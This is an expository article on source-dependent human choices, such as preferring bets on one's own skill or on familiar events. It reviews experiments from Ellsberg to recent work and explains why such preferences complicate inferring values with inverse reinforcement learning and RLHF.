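# Source-dependent human choices as a problem for learning values from behavior

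## Learning values from choices, and what it assumes about uncertainty

Source dependence is people's tendency to treat two prospects differently because their uncertainty comes from different sources, even when they think both are equally likely to pay off. For example, a person may treat a bet on a coin toss differently from a bet on their own exam result. Economists and psychologists have studied this pattern since the 1960s. It matters for artificial intelligence because several widely used methods infer what people want from their choices, using formulas that leave out the source of the uncertainty.

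In the first study of *Unpacking Overconfident Behavior* (2022), 58 students answered 50 questions from a reasoning test and then chose between bets on their own score and lotteries with stated odds. For one student, subject 9, the experimenters moved a cutoff score up and down until she no longer cared whether she bet on scoring above or below it. She reached that point at 40% of the questions right, which indicated that she thought she had a 50% chance of scoring at least that much. Yet she valued the bet on reaching that score as much as a lottery with a 62% chance of the same prize, so she would turn down a 60% lottery to bet on herself. At a believed chance of 50%, the average student found the bet on their own score as good as a 68.9% lottery, and 86.2% of the students put the figure above 50%.

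Suppose a program has to infer her values from her choices alone, without the separate measurement of her belief. Her choices are consistent with three explanations. She may believe she did well on the test, she may value winning on her own merit, which a lottery doesn't allow, or she may be more willing to bet when the uncertainty is about herself.

### Utility and subjective probability

The standard theory of such choices is subjective expected utility, which describes a person with two sets of numbers. The utility U(x) measures how much she wants outcome x. The subjective probability P(E) measures how strongly she believes that event E will happen; it is her own number, and nobody else need agree with it. A prospect that pays x if E happens and y if it does not is then worth

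P(E)U(x) + (1 − P(E))U(y)

to her, and she picks whichever prospect is worth most.

Every choice depends on both a person's probabilities and their utilities, which makes it difficult for an observer to recover either from behavior. Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), traces the usual solution to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who tied a belief of 1/3 to a willingness to bet at 2 to 1, and to the statistician Leonard Savage, who built a system of axioms on the same idea. The basic test is to ask a person which of two events they would rather stake a prize on. Since the prize is the same either way, the choice depends only on which event the person believes is more likely.

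Suppose subject 9 assigns utility 1 to the prize and 0 to no prize. The 62% lottery is then worth 0.62 and the bet on her score is worth P(E). She is indifferent between them, so the test gives P(E) = 0.62. But her belief, measured without any comparison to a lottery, was 0.50. The test overstates her belief by 12 percentage points, and an observer could not detect the error from her choices between the bet and the lotteries.

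### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, a number for each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behavior that collects as much of it as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the algorithm is given the behavior and searches for a reward that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey IRL and its older counterpart in economics in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, which captured how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

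The model behind IRL has a few moving parts. A person in state s takes action a, receives reward r(s,a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. Writing V(s′) for the value of being in the new state, the total value of the action is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over all the states that might follow. This is expected utility again, one step at a time: each possible future counts in proportion to its probability.

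Real people do not always take the best action, so researchers add a rule for mistakes and for whatever the model leaves out. The usual one is the Boltzmann rule, under which a person chooses action a with probability

exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ)

with the sum taken over all available actions a′. The number σ sets the amount of noise. Near zero, the person almost always takes the best action; when σ is very large, the choice is close to random. With two options, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in value divided by σ, so an advantage of one σ gives the better option about 73% of the choices and an advantage of two σ about 88%. Economists derive the same formula by supposing that people choose perfectly but care about things the observer cannot see. The rule is an old one and remains in everyday use: *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it as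 the standard model of an expert's actions.

To invert the rule, the observer first turns choice frequencies into differences in Q. If a person takes one of two actions 73% of the time, that action's Q-value is higher by about one σ. The observer then subtracts the value of the future from Q, which leaves the reward. This subtraction requires p(s′|s,a), the probabilities as the person sees them. IRL normally treats these beliefs as known by assuming that they equal the true probabilities, which the analyst can estimate from data. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for instance, keeps the probabilities fixed while its algorithm updates a distribution over possible rewards.

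The same method can also infer people's beliefs from their choices if the reward is treated as known. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis in which the analysts assumed a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, then inferred what servers believed about their chances with different serves.

Given a source-dependent choice like Subject 9's, each version of the program would adjust whichever quantity the analyst left free. If the program holds her belief at 50%, her indifference means that half the reward for winning on her score equals 62% of the reward for winning the lottery, so winning on her score is worth 24% more to her than winning the same money from a lottery. For the average student in the experiment, the premium would be 38%. If the program instead holds the two rewards equal, it infers that her belief is 62%.

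### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Many tasks are easier to judge than to demonstrate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which clip was better. They fitted a reward to the answers while a second algorithm learned to earn that reward. About an hour of human judgments was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Developers of language models later adopted this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), on a large scale. It is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining on text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between instruction tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.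 RLHF handles what the other two don't, which is style and preferences that are hard to put into numbers.

For a language model, the process has three stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes them in statistical terms. Developers first train the model on answers that people have written. They then collect comparisons between pairs of the model's answers and use them to fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single score r(x,y). Finally, they train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behavior.

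The reward model learns by way of the Bradley-Terry rule, which is the Boltzmann rule for two options. The probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

exp(r(x,y₁)) / (exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂)))

and it depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so the comparisons can fix only differences. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

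Unlike IRL, whose equations can include what a person believes, the standard reward model has no term for beliefs. The analyst takes the choice rule as known, infers one score per answer, and treats that score as accounting for everything that influenced the rater. Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset in which someone asked for the name of South Africa's president. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the longer answer. The rater may have known the right name, guessed it, or liked the advice to check, but the reward model gives that answer a higher score in every case.

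Some researchers have begun to include beliefs in models of human choice again. The model in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) covers people who judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen after it ends, and it lets an algorithm recover their goals even if those expectations are wrong. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) finds that when raters misjudge what the system in training can do, their preferences can lead to worse behavior. Both papers concern what raters believe, but the problem with Subject 9 was that she bet as if her chances were better than the even chance she gave herself.

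### Ellsberg's two urns

The best-known argument that such choices lie outside the standard theory comes from Ellsberg, who asked readers to imagine two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls, of which an unknown number, anywhere from 0 to 100, are red. Urn II holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A correct bet on the color of a ball drawn at random pays $100 and a wrong one pays nothing.

Asked to choose a color within either urn, people are typically indifferent. Asked to choose an urn, most would rather bet on red from Urn II than on red from Urn I, and would also rather bet on black from Urn II than on black from Urn I. No probability for the unknown urn explains both preferences:

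1. Let q be the believed probability of red in Urn I, so that black has probability 1 − q.
2. Preferring red from Urn II to red from Urn I requires 0.5 > q.
3. Preferring black from Urn II to black from Urn I requires 0.5 > 1 − q, which means q > 0.5.

The size of the prize does not matter, as long as people prefer $100 to nothing. Suspicion does not explain the pattern either, because someone who fears that the experimenter has put few red balls in Urn I should be glad to bet on black from it, unless the contents can change after the bet. A small minority prefer Urn I for both colors, and the same contradiction applies to them with the signs reversed.

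Ellsberg's evidence for how people choose was informal, gathered by his own account under "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", though he cited an almost identical experiment by J. S. Chipman with similar results. He stressed that many people, including Savage, reconsidered their preferences after seeing that they conflicted with the axioms, and decided to keep them. Even after seeing a sample of one red and one black ball from Urn I, people would still pay much less to draw from it than from Urn II.

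*Risk* is uncertainty with known probabilities, as in Urn II, while *ambiguity* is uncertainty with unknown probabilities, as in Urn I. Ellsberg argued that ambiguity depends on the amount, reliability and agreement of a person's information. He expected it to be common outside the laboratory, for example in the results of research and development or the performance of a new president. A *source of uncertainty* is a group of events that one mechanism produces. Each urn is a source, and so is a student's test score.

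The typical person choosing between the urns avoids ambiguity, but subject 9 sought it out. She preferred a bet on reaching 40% to a lottery with known and better odds, even though nobody had told her the bet's odds. A general dislike of unknown probabilities cannot explain both choices, so the broader notion of source is necessary. One proposal, the competence hypothesis, is that people like to bet where they feel knowledgeable.

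### The assumption in the formulas

Subjective expected utility requires that events a person believes equally likely be interchangeable in choice. If she gives E and F the same probability, then replacing E with F as the condition for winning should never change what she picks. People often meet this requirement within a single source, as when they are indifferent between red and black in Urn I, but their choices between the urns violate it. *Unpacking Overconfident Behavior* therefore assumes that each student's probabilities are consistent within a source, without assuming consistency across sources. It uses a separate transformation function for each source to turn belief into willingness to bet.

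IRL makes the same assumption because its formula for Q multiplies the value of each possible future by its probability and has no term for what produces that future. Suppose a driver thinks that a mountain road and a congested tunnel are equally likely to make her late. She may prefer the road because her own driving determines whether she is late. A program that has the right probabilities but doesn't represent the source of the uncertainty would infer that she likes mountains, and would recommend mountain roads even when someone else is driving.

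The noise in the Boltzmann rule cannot account for such choices, because at any setting of σ the rule predicts that a person will choose the better of two options more than half the time. To fit someone who usually bets on Urn II for red and usually bets on Urn II for black, q would still have to be both below and above one half. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, but this only moves the predicted frequencies toward one half, never past it. Ellsberg remarked in a footnote that the argument applies equally to probabilistic theories of choice, including the one R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. The rule that Christiano's team fitted to its raters is a special case of Luce's.

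For learning values, Ellsberg's more important conclusion was that if people choose among ambiguous gambles in this way, an observer cannot infer either their probabilities or their utilities from those choices. He left open the possibility of measuring belief by quite different methods. How often and how strongly do people's choices violate the assumption when the uncertainty concerns skills, markets and everyday decisions rather than urns? How inaccurate does this make a learned reward, and can better questions or a richer model of choice correct it? Decision theorists also disagree on the prior question of whether a person's preference for one source of uncertainty over another is an error to remove or part of what she wants.

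## Experiments on skill, chance and familiarity

In an experiment that William Howell published in 1971, people threw a dart at a target and spun a roulette wheel, and they won only if the dart hit and the wheel stopped on a marked section. Someone who hit the target 75% of the time and had 40% of the wheel marked would win about 30% of the games. Howell varied the difficulty of the two parts without changing the overall chance of winning. The players knew the odds of the wheel exactly and the odds of their own throw only roughly. Even so, 87% of their choices favored the dart, whereas people who simply disliked unknown probabilities would have left as much as possible to the wheel.

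Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, cite this result to support the competence hypothesis that, at equal odds, people would rather bet where they feel knowledgeable. The feeling depends on how much a person knows compared with what there is to know. Experience strengthens it, and a reminder that other people have relevant information weakens it.

### Bets matched to a person's own confidence

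Heath and Tversky tested the hypothesis with pairs of bets that the same person thought equally likely to win. They had 55 students answer 30 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history, geography and sports, and state their confidence in each answer, from 25% for a pure guess among four options up to 100%. A student who was 75% sure of an answer could then either bet on the answer or draw a chip from a bag in which 75 of the 100 chips won. Twenty-six of the students played ten of their chosen bets for $1.50 each.

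The students bet on their answers more often when they were more confident. Paid students did so 29% of the time when their confidence was 50% or lower, and 55% of the time when it was 75% or higher. Among unpaid students, the figures were 22% and 69%. Neither subjective expected utility, which gives no reason to prefer either bet, nor ambiguity aversion, which favors always drawing a chip, predicts this pattern. The preference for betting on high-confidence answers often held even at worse odds. When Heath and Tversky repeated the experiment with lotteries whose chance of winning was six percentage points higher than the stated confidence, 70% of the responses to high-confidence questions still favored the answer.

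Confidence and knowledge rise together in a quiz like this, so the students might only have been distorting the confidence scale. Heath and Tversky therefore had other people rate their knowledge separately. At the 1988 Republican convention in New Orleans, 100 volunteers gave the probability that George H. W. Bush would carry each of 13 states, rated their knowledge of each state, and chose between betting on their prediction and on a lottery matched to that probability. They bet on their prediction more often for states they knew well, at every level of judged probability, and 70% bet on it for their home state. Students who predicted football games over five weeks showed the same pattern.

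People were more willing to bet on their own predictions in fields they knew, even when they expected to be wrong. Heath and Tversky asked 108 students open questions about the future, such as which film would win the Oscar for best picture. Someone who knows film well may still give their best guess only a 30% chance. When students gave their prediction less than a 50% chance of being right, they preferred betting on it to a lottery with the same chance of winning 61% of the time in fields they knew and 36% of the time in fields they did not.

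The sharpest contrast came from 23 students who knew a lot about either politics or football and little about the other. Each predicted 20 political events and 20 football games, and a scoring rule paid them for honest probabilities. They then ranked sets of three bets with equal chances of winning: one on a prediction in their strong field, one on a prediction in their weak field, and one on a draw of chips. They put the strong field first in 192 of 345 sets, the weak field in 79 and the chips in 74. Both kinds of prediction had vague odds, so vagueness cannot explain why the students preferred one to the other. Subject 9 and her fellow students, who bet on their own test scores at worse odds, fit the same pattern.

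This preference cost the students money because they were overconfident, most of all in the field they knew best. Bets on the strong field would have won 60% of the time, bets on the weak field 64% and the lotteries 69%. Heath and Tversky estimate that people who bet on their expertise lost 15% of their expected earnings.

### Prices without probabilities

These results all depend on the probabilities that people stated. If people understate their confidence in familiar fields, the matched lottery will give them a lower chance of winning than they think the familiar bet does, and they could prefer the familiar bet for that reason alone. The overconfidence in the data is evidence against this, since people who understate their confidence should win more often than they predict. Heath and Tversky also ran an experiment that did not ask for probabilities.

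Sixty-eight Stanford students were asked how much cash would be worth as much to them as a bet that paid $15 if a given statement was true. One group priced the bet that more than 85% of Stanford undergraduates lived in campus housing, and another priced the bet that the share was lower. Two more groups did the same for the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, with a cutoff of 70%. The first pair of bets concerned a place the students knew.

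The median prices for the two sides of the familiar Stanford question were $7.50 and $10, compared with $3 and $7 for the matching sides of the unfamiliar Las Vegas question. This is Ellsberg's contradiction again, but it holds for the group and not for any one student, because different students priced each side.

Across 12 such pairs, the students valued the familiar bets at $7.12 on average and the unfamiliar ones at $5.96, a difference of nearly 20%. They valued a coin toss for the same $15 at $7, only 12 cents less than the familiar bets but over a dollar more than the unfamiliar ones. Most of the premium therefore came from reluctance to bet on what they did not know. Among the experts in football and politics, most of it came from attraction to what they knew. They strongly preferred their own field to the lottery and ranked their weak field only slightly below the lottery. Knowing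 roughly how many classmates live on campus is probably too little expertise to make a bet much more attractive than a coin toss.

### Credit, blame and what could be known

Heath and Tversky attribute the pattern to the credit and blame people get for winning and losing. A football expert can take credit for a correct pick and put a wrong one down to an upset. When someone who knows little about football wins, people call it luck, and when that person loses, they blame ignorance. A lottery brings neither credit nor blame. The balance of credit and blame is therefore best for bets in one's own field, next best for chance bets, and worst for bets in an unfamiliar field, and the 23 experts ranked the bets in that order.

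The explanation also covers a preference unrelated to expertise. Heath and Tversky gave 184 people a choice between two bets, each paying $5 for a correct guess. They could guess whether a randomly chosen stock would go up or down tomorrow, or whether it had gone up or down yesterday, without checking a newspaper. The participants knew equally little about both days, yet 67% preferred to bet on tomorrow.

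Psychologists call uncertainty about tomorrow's price largely *aleatory*, meaning that it comes from chance in the world. Uncertainty about yesterday's price is *epistemic*, meaning that the price is already settled but the person doesn't know it. The same event can move from one kind to the other without any change in its probability. Before a die is rolled, the chance of a six is one in six and nobody can know the result. After the roll, the chance is still one in six for someone who hasn't looked, but the result now exists and could be known. In a study by Wibecke Brun and Karl Teigen, people preferred to guess a die roll, the sex of a child or the result of a soccer match beforehand rather than afterwards. Most said that a correct guess would be more satisfying, and a wrong one less uncomfortable, if they made it beforehand.

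The uncertainty in Ellsberg's unknown urn is partly epistemic, because the bettor does not know how many red balls it contains. But people do not avoid epistemic uncertainty as such. A quiz answer is already right or wrong when a student bets on it, and the students still bet on their answers when they felt sure. People seem to dislike lacking information that they or others could have known.

A recent experiment bears on whether people really assign credit and blame in this way. In *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025) had people hit a cartoon mole on a touchscreen within 800 milliseconds. The feedback depended on how close they came to the center of the mole during some stretches of the game and was random during others. The game switched between the two without warning, after 28 trials on average, and after each hit the players said which kind of feedback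 they thought they were getting.

The 51 players in the analysis chose "skill" more often after good feedback than after bad. A small part of this was sound reasoning, because good feedback was slightly more common when skill counted (56% of hits, against 50% when it did not), but the rest was bias. Okamoto and colleagues fitted a model in which each player has their own limit for how close a hit must be to count as good. The average player's limit was almost twice the true one, so players thought they had hit well when they had not, and concluded that the bad feedback must be random. Players also gave more weight to good feedback than to bad, but this explained less of their answers than their inflated view of their own aim.

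So people do claim credit roughly as Heath and Tversky assume. The same finding suggests a rival explanation, that people who bet on themselves overrate their skill. This could account for Howell's dart players, and Howell's title called the result "a clear case of overconfidence". But it cannot account for the matched bets. A student who claims to be 75% sure is offered a 75% lottery whether or not that figure is inflated, so the inflation affects both sides of the choice. Overconfidence explains why people lose money betting on their own judgment, but not why they prefer those bets to lotteries they consider equally good.

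*Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity* offers a different account, based on attention instead of credit and blame. In this model, a gamble makes a person think about questions they cannot answer. The person avoids the bet if those questions are unpleasant to think about, and may seek it out if they are pleasant. A football fan, for example, may enjoy wondering who will win on Sunday but take no pleasure in wondering what an urn contains. The choices in Heath and Tversky's experiments fit this account about as well as their own, because nobody measured what the participants expected to feel.

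### Comparison with a better-known option

Craig Fox and Tversky proposed in 1995 that if ambiguity bothers people because it makes them feel ignorant, it should bother them most when they can compare the ambiguous option with a better-known one. They called this the comparative ignorance hypothesis. *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon* (Arlo-Costa and Helzner, 2005) describes the main test. Fox and Tversky asked 141 Stanford undergraduates how much they would pay for a ticket that might win $100 on the color of a poker chip. The chip came from a bag whose mix of colors was either known or unknown, as with Ellsberg's two urns. Some students priced a ticket for only one bag, while others priced tickets for both.

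Students who priced both bags were willing to pay $24.34 for the known bag and $14.85 for the unknown one. Students who saw only one bag offered $17.94 if it was the known bag and $18.42 if it was the unknown one. An observer would infer a large discount for unknown probabilities from the first group alone, but no discount from the second.

Later experiments found that comparison had a weaker effect. Chow and Sarin (2001) also found a larger price gap when people judged the two kinds of bet together, but some of the gap remained when people judged them separately. Arlo-Costa and Helzner could not reproduce the original result at all. They gave questionnaires to 97 undergraduates in a philosophy course at Carnegie Mellon and looked at the first question, which concerned only one bag and a prize of $55. In one pair of groups, students offered an average of $15.33 for the known bag and $5.42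 for the unknown one. In another pair, which received a slightly different questionnaire, the averages were $13.65 and $6.40. Everyone in a class section received the same questionnaire, so differences between sections may have added to the gap, but it appeared in both pairs.

Fox and Tversky had allowed for such results. They wrote that the aversion depends on the comparison in a person's mind, and that someone who sees only the unknown urn may think of a 50-50 urn unprompted. This is plausible, particularly for students who have seen Ellsberg's problem before. It also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since any aversion to an ambiguous bet presented alone could come from a comparison that nobody observed. Chow and Sarin draw the safer conclusion that a visible alternative makes the aversion stronger, but taking the alternative away does not reliably remove the aversion.

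### Better-informed opponents and vague beliefs

Some researchers doubt that the urn experiments reveal a dislike of ambiguity. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, points out that the experimenter usually knows, or could know, what is in the unknown urn. In everyday life it is sensible to avoid deals with someone who is better informed, such as the seller of a used car. People may apply this rule of thumb in the laboratory, where it doesn't belong, even if they don't suspect that the urn is rigged.

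Chen had other participants fill the urn, so the bettor faced unknown odds but not a better-informed experimenter. People then preferred the ambiguous bet to the one with known odds, the reverse of Ellsberg's pattern. Other attempts to remove the experimenter's advantage have had mixed results. Chen reports that Li, Turmunkh and Wakker also had fellow participants fill the urn and found no ambiguity aversion. Oechssler and Roomets had volunteers hammer nails into a board without knowing what it was for. Balls bouncing down between the nails then determined the urn's contents. Most of their participants still avoided the ambiguous bet. Chen suspects this was because the instructions said the purpose was to make the contents unpredictable.

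An informational disadvantage could also explain the low prices for the Las Vegas bets, since whoever wrote the question presumably looked up the answer. It explains less well why a football fan would turn down a lottery at equal odds, since nobody has inside information about a lottery.

A second doubt is that people avoid ambiguous bets because their beliefs are imprecise, and not because they have a taste for certainty. *Ambiguity Preferences Are Distinct from Beliefs About Risk*, a preprint, reports two experiments, with 53 and 298 participants. People learned what different colors paid by sampling from them, and then chose between options that were more or less ambiguous. The researchers compared two models of the choices:

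- Under *max-min expected utility*, also known as the multiple-priors model, a person considers a range of possible probabilities and values a bet as if the worst of them were true. Someone who thinks that Ellsberg's unknown urn may hold anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls would value a bet on red at nothing.
- Under *recursive expected utility*, the person gives each possible composition a weight, values the bet under each one, and then combines the values. The result depends on how widely the beliefs are spread and on how much the person minds the spread.

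The recursive model fitted better in both experiments, and people whose beliefs were more spread out avoided ambiguity more. Differences between age groups also had more to do with the spread of beliefs than with taste. This is good evidence that people who avoid ambiguity to different degrees may differ mainly in what they have learned. Attitudes still matter, though, at least for a bet with a single prize. If someone thinks every composition of the urn is equally likely, the average probability of drawing red is one half however wide the spread, and under standard expected utility the bet is as good as one on a fair coin. The spread therefore lowers the bet's value only for someone who dislikes the spread itself.

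Heath and Tversky had already found that experimenters can change beliefs when they mean to change only the ambiguity. They asked people to imagine working for an insurer and having estimated the chance of a defective product at 1%. When told that they felt confident in the estimate, 45% expected their next estimate to be higher, compared with 75% when told that they felt considerable uncertainty. With an estimate of 90%, the same change of wording raised the share who expected a lower figure from 29% to 58%. Many people therefore treat a vague estimate of 1% as more than 1%, and someone who pays extra to insure against it may be acting on that higher probability and have no particular feeling about ambiguity. The bets on both sides of a question avoid this problem, because believing one side is more likely means believing the other is less likely.

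### Ambiguity inside games of skill

Klein, Cerully and colleagues (2010) raised a different objection to the standard tests in *Ability, chance, and ambiguity aversion*. A bet on one's own knowledge usually differs from a lottery in several ways at once. The person has some control over the result, the odds are vague, and the vagueness comes from not knowing one's own ability exactly. Klein and colleagues wanted to know what happens when the vagueness in a game of skill has a different source.

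Forty-seven students imagined two ways of winning $100. One was a lottery with a 70% chance of winning. The other was a quiz on popular culture, in which they had to answer all ten questions correctly. A computer would draw the questions from one of two sets. About half of the university's students could answer everything in one set and about 90% could answer everything in the other, for an average of 70%. Earlier tests had indicated that students there considered their knowledge of popular culture above average, so the competence hypothesis seems to predict that they would prefer the quiz. Instead, 70.2% chose the lottery. The choice was hypothetical, and the experiment had no comparison group with a quiz of known difficulty, but the result is the opposite of what Heath and Tversky found when people bet on their own knowledge.

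In the next experiment, 153 students took ten short tests and received false results that ranged from 20% to 100%, with an average of 60%. They could then play for $5 in one of three ways:

| Game | What decided the result | Chose it for themselves | Chose it for another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Ten random draws, with between a 48% and a 73% chance of surviving them all | 15% | 23% |
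| Steady quiz | One question from each of the ten tests, with 60% correct needed to win | 58% | 56% |
| Uneven quiz | Ten questions drawn at random, perhaps several from one test, with 60% correct needed to win | 26% | 22% |

Most people preferred games of skill, especially the one that depended less on chance. Their choices were similar when they chose for somebody else with the same test results. Personal control can't explain this similarity, because they had no control over how the other person would play.

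The last experiment involved 250 students and a spelling task. The chance game offered somewhere between a 60% and 80% chance of winning $10. In each of the two skill games, a computer ran ten rounds, each with a 10% chance of requiring another spelling trial. The player lost by failing to beat the previous participant's average score in one game, or the average of all previous participants in the other. The group average was less ambiguous, because a single unknown person could be very good or very bad. Of those who chose a game of skill, 109 played against the group and 48 against the individual.

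Klein and colleagues also report that 63% chose one of the skill games, as the competence hypothesis predicts. This is weak evidence, as they partly concede, because two of the three games involved skill, and people picking at random would have chosen one of them about 67% of the time. The chance game was chosen by 93 players, almost twice as many as chose the game against an unknown individual.

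Heath and Tversky matched the odds to each person's own belief, but none of these experiments did. The students with the steady quiz heard that their chances were high, and may simply have thought it was their most likely way to win. In the spelling experiment, people who expected higher scores were more likely to choose a game of skill, as ordinary expected utility theory predicts. Still, the experiments make it doubtful that liking skill and disliking ambiguity are the same tendency. People seem to accept vague odds when the vagueness concerns their own ability, but to avoid them when it comes from which questions are drawn or who the opponent is, even in a contest of skill.

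### Local and foreign events

Outside the laboratory, people seldom choose between betting on their own skill and betting on a draw from a bag of chips. An investor may compare a domestic stock with a foreign one, with no stated odds for either. Gutierrez and Kemel (2024), in *Measuring natural source dependence*, studied choices of this kind using bets on temperatures and on presidents' approval ratings. They estimated each person's beliefs from choices about a single source, then determined how likely the person had to think a local event was to find it as good a bet as a foreign event they gave a 50% chance. If 45% is enough for the local event, the person is giving up five percentage points of probability to bet on the local source.

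| Local and foreign events | People | Average premium for the local event, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Paris and in a foreign city | 62 | 1.4 (−3.6 to 6.5) |
| The same bets, only people who might be paid | 31 | 5.2 (1.5 to 8.8) |
| Approval of Emmanuel Macron and of Donald Trump | 94 | 13.9 (8.6 to 18.9) |
| Temperature in Paris and in Belgrade | 201 | 3.0 (1.6 to 4.3) |

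On average, people preferred the local source, but the size of the premium varied widely. The largest premium may not be due to familiarity alone, since people can have strong feelings about Donald Trump, and Gutierrez and Kemel list emotion, expertise and familiarity among the influences on attitudes to a source. The premium was a few points for the temperatures, where feelings should matter less.

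Individuals differed more than the averages suggest. About 20% of the people who bet on presidents preferred the foreign one, and about 30% preferred betting on Belgrade's weather to betting on Paris's. For roughly a quarter of those who bet on presidents, the premium for the local one exceeded 25 points. In the full sample of 62, the average premium was close to zero, yet about a third of the participants treated a 50% chance as if it were at least 15 points higher or lower, some in favor of Paris and some against. Each participant in that study had a different foreign city, so different memories and levels of knowledge may have affected their choices.

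The source also affected how strongly people responded to changes in probability, which Tversky and Fox had distinguished from a general liking for a source. In the bets on presidents, raising a foreign event's believed probability by ten percentage points, starting from 50%, had the same effect as raising a local event's by 6.5. But among the people who might be paid for their bets on temperatures, ten points for a foreign event had the same effect as 12 for a local one. Gutierrez and Kemel found this second result surprising, because people usually respond less to probabilities that they find more ambiguous.

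The strongest evidence is that people, on average, favor the field they know when they believe the odds are equal. This preference appears in quizzes, election forecasts, cash prices and bets on the weather. Its size depends on what other options are offered, where the uncertainty comes from and possibly whether money is at stake, and some people have the opposite preference. A program that subtracted 14 points from everyone's apparent confidence in the local president would be about right for the average participant in that experiment, but it would make the estimate worse for the one in five who preferred the foreign president.

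## A model of choice with a separate weighting for each source

Correcting a program's estimate of even one person's beliefs requires a separate curve for each source, rather than a fixed number of percentage points. In the bets on presidents, Gutierrez and Kemel found that people responded more weakly to changes in the probability of foreign events than of local ones, so the right correction depends on how likely the event is. William Fellner suggested a similar idea in 1961, the year of Ellsberg's paper. Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2010), in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*, turned the idea into a method for measuring people's attitudes to particular sources.

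### From probabilities to decision weights

Take a bet that pays x if event E happens and a smaller amount y if it does not. Subjective expected utility multiplies U(x) by the probability P(E). A more general model puts a decision weight W(E) in its place, so that the bet is worth

W(E)U(x) + (1 − W(E))U(y)

The weight is 0 for an impossible event and 1 for a certain one, and it never falls when an event grows to include more cases. Unlike probabilities, the weights of an event and its opposite need not add up to 1. A person facing Ellsberg's unknown urn might give a weight of 0.4 to red and 0.4 to black. If winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, each bet is worth 0.4 to her. She would rather bet on the known urn, where a bet is worth 0.5, whichever color she has to pick.

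The missing 0.2 is added to the weight of the worse outcome. Red therefore has a weight of 0.4 when it wins her the prize, but a weight of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 when black wins the prize and red loses.

On its own, W is too flexible to be of much use, because every event may have its own weight. An urn with balls of eight colors would require 254 separate numbers, whereas ordinary probabilities require seven. The next step is therefore to assume that people act on consistent probabilities within each source. If a person thinks that two events from one source are equally likely, she is indifferent between betting on them, so they must have equal weights. The weight of an event then depends only on its probability and on its source S:

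W(E) = w_S(P(E))

The function w_S, called the *source function*, increases from 0 for impossible events to 1 for certain ones. The model now needs seven probabilities and one source function to describe choices about the urn with eight colors.

Because the curve always rises, the likelier of two events from the same source also has the greater weight. The betting test of Ramsey and Savage therefore still works within a source, and someone indifferent between red and black in the unknown urn gives each a probability of one half. Preferring the known urn, whether the bet is on red or black, now means only that w_unknown(0.5) is lower than w_known(0.5), so Ellsberg's two preferences no longer contradict each other.

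### Chance as the yardstick

Even when the odds are known, many people give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones, which helps to explain why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Known chances therefore have their own weighting curve, w. If a person finds a bet on E exactly as attractive as a lottery with a chance m of the same prize, the utility of the prize cancels out and w(m) = w_S(P(E)). The matching probability, m, measures the person's attitude to the source relative to their attitude to known chances. For subject 9, P(E) was 0.50 and m was 0.62.

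Researchers often simplify the relation between the two to a straight line for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1:

m = c + dP

Impossible events still match a chance of 0 and certain events a chance of 1, so there is usually a jump at each end. The jump at the bottom is c and the jump at the top is 1 − c − d. Two indexes summarize the line:

- The insensitivity index, a = 1 − d, is the sum of the two jumps.
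- The pessimism index, b = 1 − d − 2c, is the top jump minus the bottom one.

Putting the indexes back into the equation makes their roles clearer:

m = P + a(½ − P) − b/2

Insensitivity moves each probability toward one half, by a fraction *a* of the distance. Pessimism then subtracts *b*/2, whatever the probability. At *P* = ½ the insensitivity term is zero, so subject 9's answer implies that her *b* was −0.24 but doesn't determine her *a*. The average student's 68.9% implies a *b* of about −0.38. The matching probabilities of an event and its opposite always add up to 1 − *b*, because the person's beliefs cancel out. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) builds on this kind of cancellation to measure both indexes without knowing beliefs.

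Suppose Nadia, who lives in Lyon, can bet on the local temperature or a foreign stock index. She has a = 0.1 and b = 0 for the temperature, and a = 0.5 and b = 0.1 for the index. Assume also that she takes known odds at face value, so her matching probabilities equal her decision weights.

| Nadia's believed probability | Matching probability, Lyon temperature | Matching probability, foreign index |
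|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 25% |
| 37.5% | 38.75% | 38.75% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 86% | 65% |

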